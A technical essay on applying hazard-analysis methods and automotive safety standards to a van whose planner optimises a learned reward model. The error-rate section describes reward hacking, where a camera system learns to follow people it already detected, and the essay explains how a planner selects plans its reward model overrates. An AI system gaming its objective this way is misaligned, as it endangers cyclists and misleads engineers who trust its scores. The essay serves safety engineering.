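In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and the effect of each failure, first on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system. They usually also rate how severe each failure is, how often it happens and how easy it is to detect.

One entry for the van would describe a reward model that scores a close pass above a wide one. The planner therefore ranks the close pass first, and the van passes a cyclist at 70 centimetres. Severity is high, and detection is poor because nothing has broken and no fault code appears. Frequency is harder to estimate, and the last part of this section covers it.

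The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 also describes process FMEA, in which engineers go through the steps of making something instead of its parts. It suggests the method for offline training, to find and remove sources of bias and limitation. For the van's reward model, such an analysis might include these entries:

- While recording clips, the team drives where deliveries are frequent and cyclists are rare, and ends up with 20 cyclist pairs out of 10,000.
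- While comparing clips, the viewers watch footage from a camera angle that makes 70 centimetres look like a metre.
- While fitting the model, the algorithm has very little incentive to fit the cyclist pairs.
- While checking the model, the team uses clips with the same mix of scenes. If the model got every cyclist pair wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.
- After release, the planning team increases the number of candidate plans from 100 to 1,000 without telling the people who checked the reward model.

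Process FMEA avoids the objection that a reward model has no physical output, because each entry concerns something people or programs did during development. It would work almost as well for the second van, whose developers also record data, fit a model and check the result.

TR 5469 is less helpful about how one learned model affects another. It lists four things to consider when modelling faults in machine learning: the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine learning lifecycle and the safety lifecycle. An engineer can apply this list to a reward model, which has its own data sets and learning process. But when developers use a reward model to train a policy, they run two training processes, and the reward model produced by the first is an input to the second. An effect in the analysis of the reward model ("close passes score too highly") therefore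 has to reappear as a cause in the analysis of the policy ("the policy learned to pass close"). An engineer who did one process FMEA for the policy and treated the reward model as part of the equipment would miss this fault, even though they had followed the text.

### STPA and training as a control loop

In STPA, the analyst first identifies the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in some context, and the analyst looks for four kinds: an action that is missing, one that is wrong in the circumstances, one that comes too early, too late or out of order, and one that stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst describes how each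 unsafe control action could come about, in what are called loss scenarios.

On the road, the planner is the controller and the van is the process. Commanding the van to pass 70 centimetres from a cyclist is an unsafe control action, and a reward model that overrates close passes is one loss scenario that could lead to it.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for each stage of development. When they tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, one of the unsafe control actions they found was "Incomplete reward function design", for example when a developer forgets a secondary goal. They argue that ordinary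 STPA cannot identify such an action because none of its control loops include a developer.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to an experimental insulin pump whose doses a reinforcement learning agent would set. The analysis covered the pump in operation, with no developer in the diagram, and produced seven loss scenarios, one of which was improper design of the reward function. Ordinary STPA can therefore identify a bad reward as a possible cause of a bad dose. If the diagram includes a development loop, the analyst can also treat the bad reward as someone's action and ask whether that person acted too late or without the right information.

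Rismani and colleagues also drew this loop. The developer is the controller, and a doctor advises the developer. The control actions include specifying the reward function, building the training environment, choosing the inputs, tuning the settings and deciding when to evaluate. In one loss scenario, the reward favours a quick drop in blood glucose over the patient's long-term health.

The developer's loop contains a smaller one, in which the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the policy acts, and the reward comes back as feedback. If the reward is wrong, the algorithm is like a plant operator with a faulty gauge, who can follow every procedure correctly and still overheat the boiler. This is a natural way to explain the problem to safety engineers, who know a great deal about faulty gauges.

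The diagram has to change when the reward is learned from data. A developer who writes a reward by hand sets it directly, but the van's developers chose the clips, the viewers and the training settings, and training produced the reward function. Rismani and colleagues similarly observe that, for learned models in general, developers control the data and the design choices but not what the model learns. These developers therefore cannot take the action "specify the reward", so the analyst has to examine the actions they do take.

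STPA's four kinds of unsafe action fit the mistakes a team can make in building and using a reward model. An action is missing when nobody collects comparisons that involve cyclists. An action is wrong in the circumstances when the team asks viewers to judge safety from clips that don't show the gap. An action comes too early when the team trains a policy before anyone has checked the reward model against the safety requirements. An action goes on too long when the team keeps training against a fixed reward model until the policy behaves in ways that no viewer ever judged. This last problem, over-optimisation, fits an existing STPA category, although researchers write about it as a special difficulty of machine learning.

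The loop also shows where feedback is missing. The viewers compared their clips before the planner was finished, and nobody has shown them the plans it now ranks highly. Rismani and colleagues found gaps of this kind in all three of the systems they studied, such as when one group developed a model from a data set that another group had built earlier. In the van's case, developers could close this gap by showing the viewers pairs of plans that the planner ranks highly, including plans near cyclists, and then retraining.

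Of the four methods, STPA deals best with the dependence on an optimiser, because its diagram includes the optimiser. It also takes the most work. Qi and colleagues rate the time, cost and difficulty of their extended version as high, compared with low for ordinary STPA.

### RL-STPA and a drone in the wind

RL-STPA adapts STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning. A conventional autopilot has separate modules for navigation and obstacle avoidance, and an analyst can draw the control loops between them, but a policy trained end to end is a single network with no such loops to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases and test the policy on each.

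The example is a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The hazards include coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The researchers trained one policy for the whole mission over 20 million time steps, then split the mission into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance, in which the drone must fly from one side of a tree to a target on the other.

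With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded on every flight, as it did in wind of 2.25 m/s. Success then fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The rates for the single tree without wind, the three trees and the 9 m/s wind each come from 20 simulated flights. Twenty flights are enough to show that wind is a serious problem, but not much more. If the 18 m/s figure also comes from 20 flights, the difference between 9 and 18 m/s is three flights. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

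A larger problem is the choice of measure. Every flight in the calm condition succeeded, but the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which the analysis defines as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to the baseline, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The success rate supports that conclusion better than their list of hazards does. Slides from an earlier presentation, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, state that the drone kept the minimum separation in the baseline condition, which contradicts the analysis.

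This analysis considers the reward only as a way to fix the policy. After the tests, the team added training stages with wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space, but the slides report that success rose from 55% to 95% and attribute the increase to training with wind. Neither source isolates the effect of the penalty. The work is therefore good evidence that hazard analysis can find weaknesses in a policy, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the method can do the same for a reward.

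The method would also be hard to transfer to a learned objective. RL-STPA relies on developers being able to train a policy on a complete reward function and then evaluate it on selected portions of that function. For obstacle avoidance, the team used a hand-written penalty based on distance, which is zero at the separation limit and falls to −5 at contact. A neural reward model gives a whole plan one number, so developers can't isolate the part about cyclists. The van's developers would have to write their own measure of passing distance for the test. That would be a good idea anyway, because a measure taken from the reward model would contain the same mistake.

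### The reward as a listed cause

A University of York project on the safe use of autonomous systems to dismantle nuclear facilities has come closer to analysing the reward itself. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) reviews the project, whose analysis of a robot arm lists an inaccurate derived reward function as a cause. "Derived" could describe a reward that engineers worked out from requirements or one that a model learned from data, so the entry is broad enough to include the van's problem. However, listing this cause is far from having a method for checking whether a particular reward is accurate.

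The most complete example is *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, in which Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) analysed an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor first chooses a dose, then sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant examined this workflow using SHARD, a method similar to HAZOP but designed for flows of information. Its guidewords are omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

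The team concentrated on one hazard, a sudden change in the dose of vasopressor, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack. They identified 19 possible causes, ranging from a kink in the line to a doctor who accepts bad advice because they trust the machine too much. Cause 11 is a coarse reward function. As a safety engineer would hope, the team derived a requirement on the reward function from this cause, namely that it be appropriate and allow recognition of the desired clinical outcome.

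The team then measured the hazard, sudden dose changes, in the records of 2,160 patients. They counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one dose to the next. Under the clinicians' decisions, 3% of patients (60) had at least one sudden change, compared with 35% (756) under the original AI policy. After the team changed the design and retrained the policy, the share fell to 8% (170).

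Jia and colleagues did not change the reward. It still gave 15 points if the patient survived for 90 days and took away 15 otherwise, with smaller adjustments for organ failure and blood lactate. They gave the policy a new input, the change relative to the previous dose, and added a term to the training loss that penalised large jumps. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the coarse reward was a cause. They judged that the new policy met the requirement to be close to clinical practice, although its rate of sudden changes was still almost three times the clinicians'.

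The repair puts the rule against sudden changes in the training loss, not in the reward function. An assessor who read only the reward function would therefore get an incomplete account of what the developers wanted.

In a related study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did change the reward. They examined the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis adviser trained with a reward for survival at 90 days. With help from expert clinicians, they defined four dangerous scenarios, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the data matched one of these scenarios. They had found by trial and error that this penalty was enough to alter the policy.

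Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions, the original AI made 20,079, and the retrained AI made 18,929. The penalty therefore reduced the AI's unsafe decisions by about 6%, a small improvement for a change aimed directly at them. The counts also come from the same data that the developers used for training. Some of the "unsafe" decisions may have been right, because clinicians sometimes have a reason for an unusual dose that isn't in the records.

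Festor and colleagues also report that the estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. They caution that this estimate depends directly on the reward function, a point that applies well beyond medicine. They had just made the reward function harsher, so a lower figure was to be expected, and one can't tell from the two numbers whether patients would be worse off.

In the insulin, braking, drone and sepsis studies, people wrote the reward by hand, so a team that found a fault could add 30 points or a distance penalty. The van's reward is a neural network, and its developers can't fix a fault by editing a line. They can collect more comparisons and retrain, hoping that the scores for cyclists improve and the others don't get worse. They can also add a hand-written term alongside the learned score, but then their objective is no longer entirely learned.

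### Guidewords need an intent

HAZOP and related methods look for deviations from design intent. "Less coolant" is meaningful because a drawing specifies the right amount. For a learned policy, developers usually have a similar reference, such as a written requirement, a reward function or a set of recorded drives. For a hand-written reward, the reference is what the designer was trying to achieve. Developers turn to a learned reward largely because nobody managed to write the intent down, so the analysis lacks a written reference.

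Jia and colleagues met a small version of this problem in the sepsis analysis. They dropped the guideword "early" because clinical researchers were still investigating whether it is better to give vasopressors sooner. Without an agreed right time, they could not class any dose as too early. The van's developers would face the same problem repeatedly. To apply "less" and "more", they would need an agreed value for how long a van should wait behind a slow cyclist while a queue builds up, or how much braking a passenger should accept so that a pedestrian can cross a little sooner.

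The guideword table for the van worked only because it concerned the distance from a cyclist. Traffic rules in many countries set a minimum for this distance, and most people would agree that more distance is safer, even if they disagreed about the figure. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 notes the general difficulty that AI development can begin with vague goals. It adds that a vague specification may undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification.

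A hazard analysis can start from the possible losses and leave the reward until later. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, did this with a language model's help for an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of people and organisations with an interest in the app, 145 losses that these might suffer and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. A similar exercise for the van would have listed cyclists at the start, and somebody might then have noticed that only 20 of the 10,000 pairs showed one. Festor and colleagues, more modestly, wrote down a few decisions that almost any doctor would call dangerous, and this worked without a consensus on the best treatment for sepsis.

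Both approaches give the analyst an intent, but only for what people can state. A reward model could pass every guideword question about passing distances, red lights and stopping distances, and still wrongly score the trade-offs it was learned to capture. The analysis is still worth doing, because many of the worst injuries probably come from breaking rules that people can state.

### Error rates and optimisers

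Hazard analysis usually ends with an estimate of how often a failure will occur. For the drone, a simulated success rate of 55% in a 9 m/s wind is a meaningful prediction because the wind does not depend on the policy's weaknesses. If the simulation is realistic, real flights in that wind should fail about as often as the simulated ones.

A reward model's error rate in testing does not carry over directly to the road. Suppose the van's developers test the reward model on 1,000 plans and find that it badly overrates one of them, a close pass. One in 1,000 would be too low a frequency to enter on the FMEA form, because the planner always picks the highest-scoring candidate and overrating a plan raises its score. Overrated plans will therefore make up a far larger share of the van's choices than of the candidates, and the difference will grow with a better planner.

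TR 5469 describes an extreme case of reward hacking. A camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow those it has already detected, which scores very highly but may cause it to miss critical events elsewhere. A designer who imagined the camera sweeping back and forth would have thought this flaw in the reward too unlikely to matter. UKRI's *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a research grant summary, gives the same warning about learned rewards.

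Policies also make errors that concentrate in particular situations, and an attacker can seek those situations out. In normal operation, however, no one around the second van is searching for the scenes its policy handles worst. The first van's own software searches for high scores several times a second, by design.

An analyst can still fill in the form, but the frequency should come from the plans that the planner actually selects, and it should lapse whenever somebody changes the planner, even if the reward model stays the same. Until those figures exist, a cautious analyst would assume that the van will make the error whenever a plan containing it is available. Analysts who use STPA already work this way, because they assume the worst-case environment, which for a reward model includes the optimiser as a large part, and don't need a probability.

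## The learned objective as a specification: ISO 26262 and SOTIF

Once the van's developers know which harms to prevent, they write requirements. ISO 26262 arranges this work in the shape of a V. Down the left side, engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the whole vehicle. They then refine that goal step by step into requirements on individual pieces of hardware and software. At the bottom, they build the parts. Up the right side, they test each part, and finally the vehicle, against the requirements written at the same level.

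In this scheme, a system is correct if it matches its specification. A learned policy belongs at the bottom of the V, as an unusual way of building a part. A learned objective is harder to place because it is also software, which belongs at the bottom, but the planner uses its scores as the description of good driving, which belongs on the left side of the V.

### Treating the reward model as a requirement

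Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains rules for writing safety requirements. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2011), requires each safety requirement to be unambiguous, comprehensible, atomic, internally consistent, feasible and verifiable. The corresponding clause in the second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), has the same title.

Suppose the van's developers entered "follow the plan with the highest score" in their requirements database and attached the neural reward model. It would do as follows:

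| Quality | Meaning | Result for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | People share an understanding of the requirement | Fails, because anybody can compute a score of 1.5 but nobody knows what it permits |
| Comprehensible | A reader one level up or down understands it | Fails for a neural network, but a sum of five readable weights would pass |
| Atomic | Nobody could split it into several requirements at the same level | Fails, because one number covers cyclists, queues, comfort and time |
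| Internally consistent | It does not contradict itself | Passes |
| Feasible | Engineers can implement it with the resources and technology they have | Passes |
| Verifiable | Engineers can check whether the system meets it | Passes in a narrow sense, because they can check that the van follows the scores but not that the scores are right |

The criteria a reward model meets are more worrying than the ones it fails. It is internally consistent because it gives each plan a numerical score, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The viewers who compared the clips can hold all three of those preferences. If equally large majorities hold them, training gives the three plans the same score, which hides the disagreement. The reward model is also feasible as a requirement because any list of scores has a highest one, even if every plan on the list is dangerous.

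Completeness causes a similar problem. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), a paper on a notation for traffic scenarios, lists completeness among the mandatory properties of a specification under ISO 26262, along with consistency between requirements. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define a complete specification as one that admits exactly one output for each legal input. The reward model meets that definition, apart from ties. A reviewer can find that a written specification omits cyclists, but a reward model still assigns a score when cyclists are present, which hides the omission. The paper on traffic scenarios more usefully suggests judging completeness relative to something else, such as the results of the hazard analysis. The van's developers would then look for a statement about each hazard, and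 would find none about cyclists.

The failure to be atomic also makes it harder to address risks one at a time. In ordinary software, engineers usually design the measure against each risk so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and then test it separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 points out that engineers can't do this with training data, because examples added to deal with one risk can affect how the model handles another. If the van's developers add 2,000 comparisons about cyclists, the scores for pedestrians may change too.

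These rules apply to requirements, not to the parts engineers build, so the requirements on the second van's policy network must be atomic and comprehensible, but the network itself doesn't have to be. The first van's developers could claim the same exemption for their reward model by calling it a part and writing requirements for it. This is the right approach, but it means writing down what the model should reward, which they had hoped to learn from the viewers.

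### What training data replaces

The lack of a written reference is an old problem in automotive machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the standard's first edition and found that machine learning affects five areas of it: identifying hazards, analysing faults, using training sets, learning a whole system instead of one component, and applying the required software techniques. About 40% of the techniques for individual software components did not apply to learned components at all.

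Salay and colleagues noted that a training set covers only its examples, not the unlimited number of inputs a specification can cover. Training also doesn't verify the finished model, which is correct with respect to its training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. They recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification where nobody can write one, as with recognising pedestrians, and requiring partial specifications instead.

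Salay and Czarnecki later estimated how much a missing specification costs. They took the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262, gave double weight to the highly recommended ones, and calculated the share that remained usable:

| Component | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, but with no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specified, but not readable | 26% | 97% |

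They gave no figures for a component that is neither specified nor readable, but such a component can't do better than the lower figure in each column, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain usable. The first van's reward model is close to this case. The second van's network is just as hard to read, but engineers can specify much of its behaviour in metres and seconds, so more of the testing methods remain usable.

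The 2017 paper also discusses reward functions in its treatment of hazards. A vehicle might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, or exploit a weakness in its sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close to other cars. Salay and colleagues concluded that engineers can trace such behaviour to faults, so it fits within the existing guidelines of ISO 26262. This conclusion is reasonable for a hand-written reward, where the fault might be a missing penalty, but less convincing for the van, whose training code may contain no errors. Their argument about training sets describes the van's problem better, but they did not apply it to rewards.

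TR 5469 generalises that argument. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the chosen training data and the loss function, if there is one, replace a formal specification of how the system should operate. Engineers then have trouble tracing a particular behaviour to its source, because no individual statement covers it.

For the second van, the recorded drives and the measure of difference L replace a specification of how to drive. The first van involves two such replacements. The 10,000 comparisons and their loss function replace a specification of what the reward model should score highly, and the reward model's scores then replace a specification of how to drive. An assessor who wants to know why the van passed so close can trace the decision to a score, and the score to a network. That network was trained on thousands of choices by viewers, hardly any of which concerned cyclists.

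If developers use the reward model to train a policy, it serves as a loss function. TR 5469 treats a loss function as something people define, but the reward model is itself trained.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed that before using machine learning, a team should check whether it can specify the safety requirement completely and, if so, program that requirement. This rule would avoid part of the problem. A minimum passing distance can be specified completely, provided the van's perception system has found the cyclist, so the van's developers should not have left it to the reward model.

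### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. It attributes them to two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or inadequate description of a function, such as a specification for automatic braking that ignores trailers. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a camera's inability to see through fog. Insufficiencies of specification can occur at the level of the whole vehicle or one of its elements, while performance insufficiencies occur in the elements.

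An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition in the driving scenario, such as a bank of fog, sets off a dangerous reaction. For the first van, the triggering condition is a cyclist ahead and a car in the opposite lane, because the van would then have to wait before it could pass the cyclist with a wide gap. The dangerous reaction also requires the planner to include a close pass among its candidate plans. Developers who look for triggering conditions only in weather and traffic will miss this.

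The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For Area 2, they change the system and retest it in the known scenarios. For Area 3, they have to look for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The overtaking scene starts in Area 3 and should move to Area 2 when somebody discovers it.

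To make that move, the team needs a way to recognise that the scene is hazardous. If it uses the reward model to grade test drives, the close pass gets the best possible score and the team puts the scene in Area 1, as known and harmless. More testing of the same kind would then make the team more confident in this wrong classification.

A planner upgrade can also move a scenario between areas, because a finer search may find a close pass that the old planner never proposed. The team would have to recheck the scenarios in Area 1 after such a change, even though the reward model and the streets have not changed.

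ISO's introduction to the standard lists causes of hazardous behaviour in systems without the faults that ISO 26262 covers, and says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. One of them is "unexpected behaviour due to decision making algorithm and/or divergent human expectations", which describes the close pass well.

Annex D has more specific material, which is guidance and not a set of requirements. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a slide presentation on AI standards, lists section D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning", among the automotive texts on the subject. In the pre-publication draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), D.2 is about six pages long and follows ten pages of guidance on specifying a driving policy. "Driving policy" here means the strategy and rules for how a vehicle should behave, not a trained network.

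This division suits the second van, whose developers can use D.1 to describe how the van should drive and D.2 for the network that learns to do it. The first van's reward model belongs under both headings, because it is a trained network that also serves as the driving rules. A careful team would still keep the two apart by writing a driving policy without consulting the reward model and then judging the model against that policy.

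### Three ways to class the close pass

The developers could classify the first van's close pass as a malfunction, an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. They have to decide which of the two standards applies, because ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

The van's close pass was not a malfunction under ISO 26262, because the van was designed to follow the highest score and did so. The standard also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a function works when it is free of faults. The argument for a malfunction is that ISO 26262's definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Nobody intended the van to pass so close, and Salay and colleagues would trace the problem to a fault in the reward. The pass would have been a malfunction if a memory error had altered the network's weights, a bug had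 swapped the preferred and rejected clips, or a technician had installed last year's model, but none of these happened.

A performance insufficiency is more plausible, because a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would have prevented the close pass. However, a shortfall has to be measured against a required level of performance, and the developers probably set one only for overall accuracy, which the 20 cyclist pairs barely affect.

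An insufficiency of specification therefore fits best. The developers specified no minimum gap for the van and did not require the reward model to rank passes by their effect on cyclists, so the specification was incomplete for both the vehicle and one of its elements. If they added those requirements, the same reward model would fall short of them and would have a performance insufficiency. The class depends on what has been written down because the classes exist to direct the repair, and the team has to supply the missing requirements first.

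Suppose instead that the camera angle made 70 centimetres look like a metre, so that the viewers really did prefer the close pass. A perfect reward model would reproduce their mistake, and the van would be just as dangerous. Since the model would be performing as intended, the only fault would be in the specification.

Each reading leads to different work:

| Reading | What the developers have to do | Main weakness |
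|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Find and correct the fault, and develop the reward model with the rigour that its ASIL demands | There may be no fault, and careful training on the same 20 pairs can give the same scores |
| Insufficiency of specification | Write the missing requirements, update the design and repeat the analysis of hazards and scenarios | Some of what people want is hard to write down |
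| Performance insufficiency | Find the triggering conditions, improve the model or restrict the van, and evaluate the remaining risk | A better fit to the viewers' choices does not help if the viewers were wrong |

Under the last two readings, the developers can choose from the measures in ISO 21448, which include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority. They could retrain the reward model on data that includes more cyclists, keep the van off streets with busy cycle lanes, or have a remote operator decide when to overtake.

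The second van is easier to classify. If it pulls out late or leaves an erratic gap, it falls short of the drivers it was trained to imitate, which is a performance insufficiency. More recordings and more training are sensible responses. The van could also have an insufficiency of specification if the developers recorded drivers who habitually pass too close, but measuring the gaps in the recordings would reveal this.

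A training-time objective is the easiest to misclassify. The reward model is not in the vehicle, and ISO 21448 attributes performance insufficiencies to elements of the system, so an investigator would naturally look at the policy. If the investigator decides the policy performs badly and orders more training against the same reward model, the policy will get better at passing close. The team should therefore check which behavior the reward model scores highly before trying to improve the policy.

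Methods for finding performance problems may not reveal this kind of mistake. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, distinguish uncertainty about what safe behaviour is from uncertainty about whether a model will behave safely in all conditions. To address the second kind, they trained several reinforcement learning agents for a simple grid world and used disagreement between them as a warning that a situation was unfamiliar. They also had to allow for harmless disagreement, where several actions are equally good. The method suits a policy that meets an unfamiliar situation, but if the van's developers trained five policies on the same faulty reward model, all five could agree on the close pass, so there would be no warning.

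### The next editions

Neither standard is likely to settle the question soon. ISO's list of main changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 includes trucks, motorcycles, semiconductors and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. Work on a third edition is well advanced. DIN's project entry *Road vehicles* says the revision of Part 2 began on 21 October 2024 and gives it a draft international standard number. ISO's catalogue entry *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* says a 12-week ballot on the draft of that part began on 14 October 2026, so voting should close in early January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from a safety certification company, predicted publication in 2027 and listed AI among the topics that needed updating.

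The draft Part 8 still covers only malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 broaden its definition of a hazard to include harm from interactions between people and vehicles when nothing malfunctions. Nine years later, that kind of harm still falls under ISO 21448.

The revision of ISO 21448 is at a much earlier stage. DIN records that the project began on 14 October 2025, and ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a working draft under study since 3 July 2026. The draft's scope describes functional insufficiencies in the same words as the 2022 edition and still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. In December 2026, the van's developers therefore work to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and they will probably face the same boundary between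 the two standards in the next editions.

### Written requirements above the reward

A safety engineer could object that the problem is smaller than it looks. People derive safety goals from the hazard analysis and write them in plain language, and these goals take priority over everything else in the design. The reward model can then rank the plans that meet these goals in any order. On this view, it replaces the specification of comfort and speed but not of safety.

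For the close pass, the objection is correct. Salay and Czarnecki express a partial specification as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input I to a component that computes the function F,

if I satisfies the precondition, then (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition.

The van's precondition could be that a cyclist is ahead, and its postcondition that the chosen plan stays at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist. A partial specification must permit at least one output for each legal input, and this one normally does because the van can wait behind the cyclist. Of the two original plans, the rule eliminates the 70-centimetre pass and leaves the wide one, so the regret falls from 3 to zero. The reward model still has the same error, but it no longer affects this choice.

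Written requirements can also cover other harms that people can name, measure and limit, such as running a red light, speeding or following too closely. Engineers can trace each requirement to a hazard and test it separately, which they can't do with a reward model.

But a partial specification usually permits more than one output, and the learned objective determines which one the system selects. With a cyclist ahead, the van could pass 1.5 metres away at 50 km/h, pass 2 metres away at 25 km/h, or follow for five minutes while impatient drivers behind start to overtake. All three satisfy the rule, though they are not equally safe. The team could add a rule about speed, but it would then need others for wet roads, children, hills and wobbling riders. Eventually it would be writing the full specification it had expected the reward model to replace.

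Rules can also conflict. If an oncoming car drifts over the centre line, the van may have to either move towards the cyclist or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. Every plan then breaks a rule, so the violations have to be ranked. Unless the developers have written that ranking, the reward model will determine it. Because nobody can define pedestrians completely, Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing a rule about them with a stricter one about all obstacles. They note that this does not work in a similar case, when a vehicle has to hit one of two obstacles, because it then matters which is a pedestrian.

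Finally, written rules cover only the hazards that the analysis found. If the team overlooked wheelchair users in the road, the van has no rule about them, so its behaviour around them depends on the reward model. The same omission would affect the second van, but its recordings might include drivers who slowed down for a wheelchair without being told to.

The developers can leave less to the objective by writing requirements for the reward model itself. For example, they can require every plan that keeps 1.5 metres from a cyclist to score higher than every available plan that doesn't. This requirement is understandable, concerns one thing and can be tested. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a team can use such partial specifications to choose training data, select a type of model, guide training, check the trained model and monitor its outputs in operation. The requirement still depends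 on perception, because the van has to recognise a cyclist before it can apply the rule.

The two vans also behave differently within the same rules. If the recorded drivers usually left 1.8 metres, the second van will tend to leave about 1.8 metres, and a 1.5-metre minimum will matter only when it performs unusually badly. The first van looks for the manoeuvre that its reward model scores highest. If that model gives little value to extra space, the van will pass at 1.5 metres whenever doing so saves a second. The first van's developers therefore have to set each limit at a value they would accept on every trip.

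## Training data for an objective: ISO/PAS 8800

Once the van's developers have written requirements for the reward model, they need training data that will produce a model that meets them. Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argue, much as TR 5469 does, that training data captures the requirements a trained algorithm should satisfy. An assessor therefore has to examine the data as closely as a written specification. For road vehicles, the main guidance on how to do this is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, sooner than a full International Standard.

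### What the specification covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers any AI method but focuses on machine learning. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also adds a causal model that traces an insufficiency to its sources. The older standards still cover hazard analysis, so work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with safety requirements already assigned to the AI system.

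ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that AI in vehicles is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project. This lets the van's team handle an unusual component such as a reward model, but an assessor has no fixed list of requirements to check the team's work against.

The introduction also relates the document's guidance to usage levels A1, A2 and C in TR 5469. The van's reward model runs in the vehicle and has its own safety requirements, so it is in scope. A training-time objective belongs to level B1, which the introduction does not list.

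### From a risk target to an error rate

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends that developers derive requirements for an AI system from functional requirements, the safety requirements assigned to the system, the definition of its input space, its safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation.

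Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a camera system that detects stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets a limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers use the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of signs on a typical route to derive a requirement that the detector find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. They then translate this, along with requirements on false detections and position, into a minimum mean average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 0.90. Each requirement on the training data traces back to that minimum or to the conditions in which the detector must achieve it.

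*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 starts by assuming someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but can still ask a person to take over. Breaking down the risk this way is even harder for a reward model.

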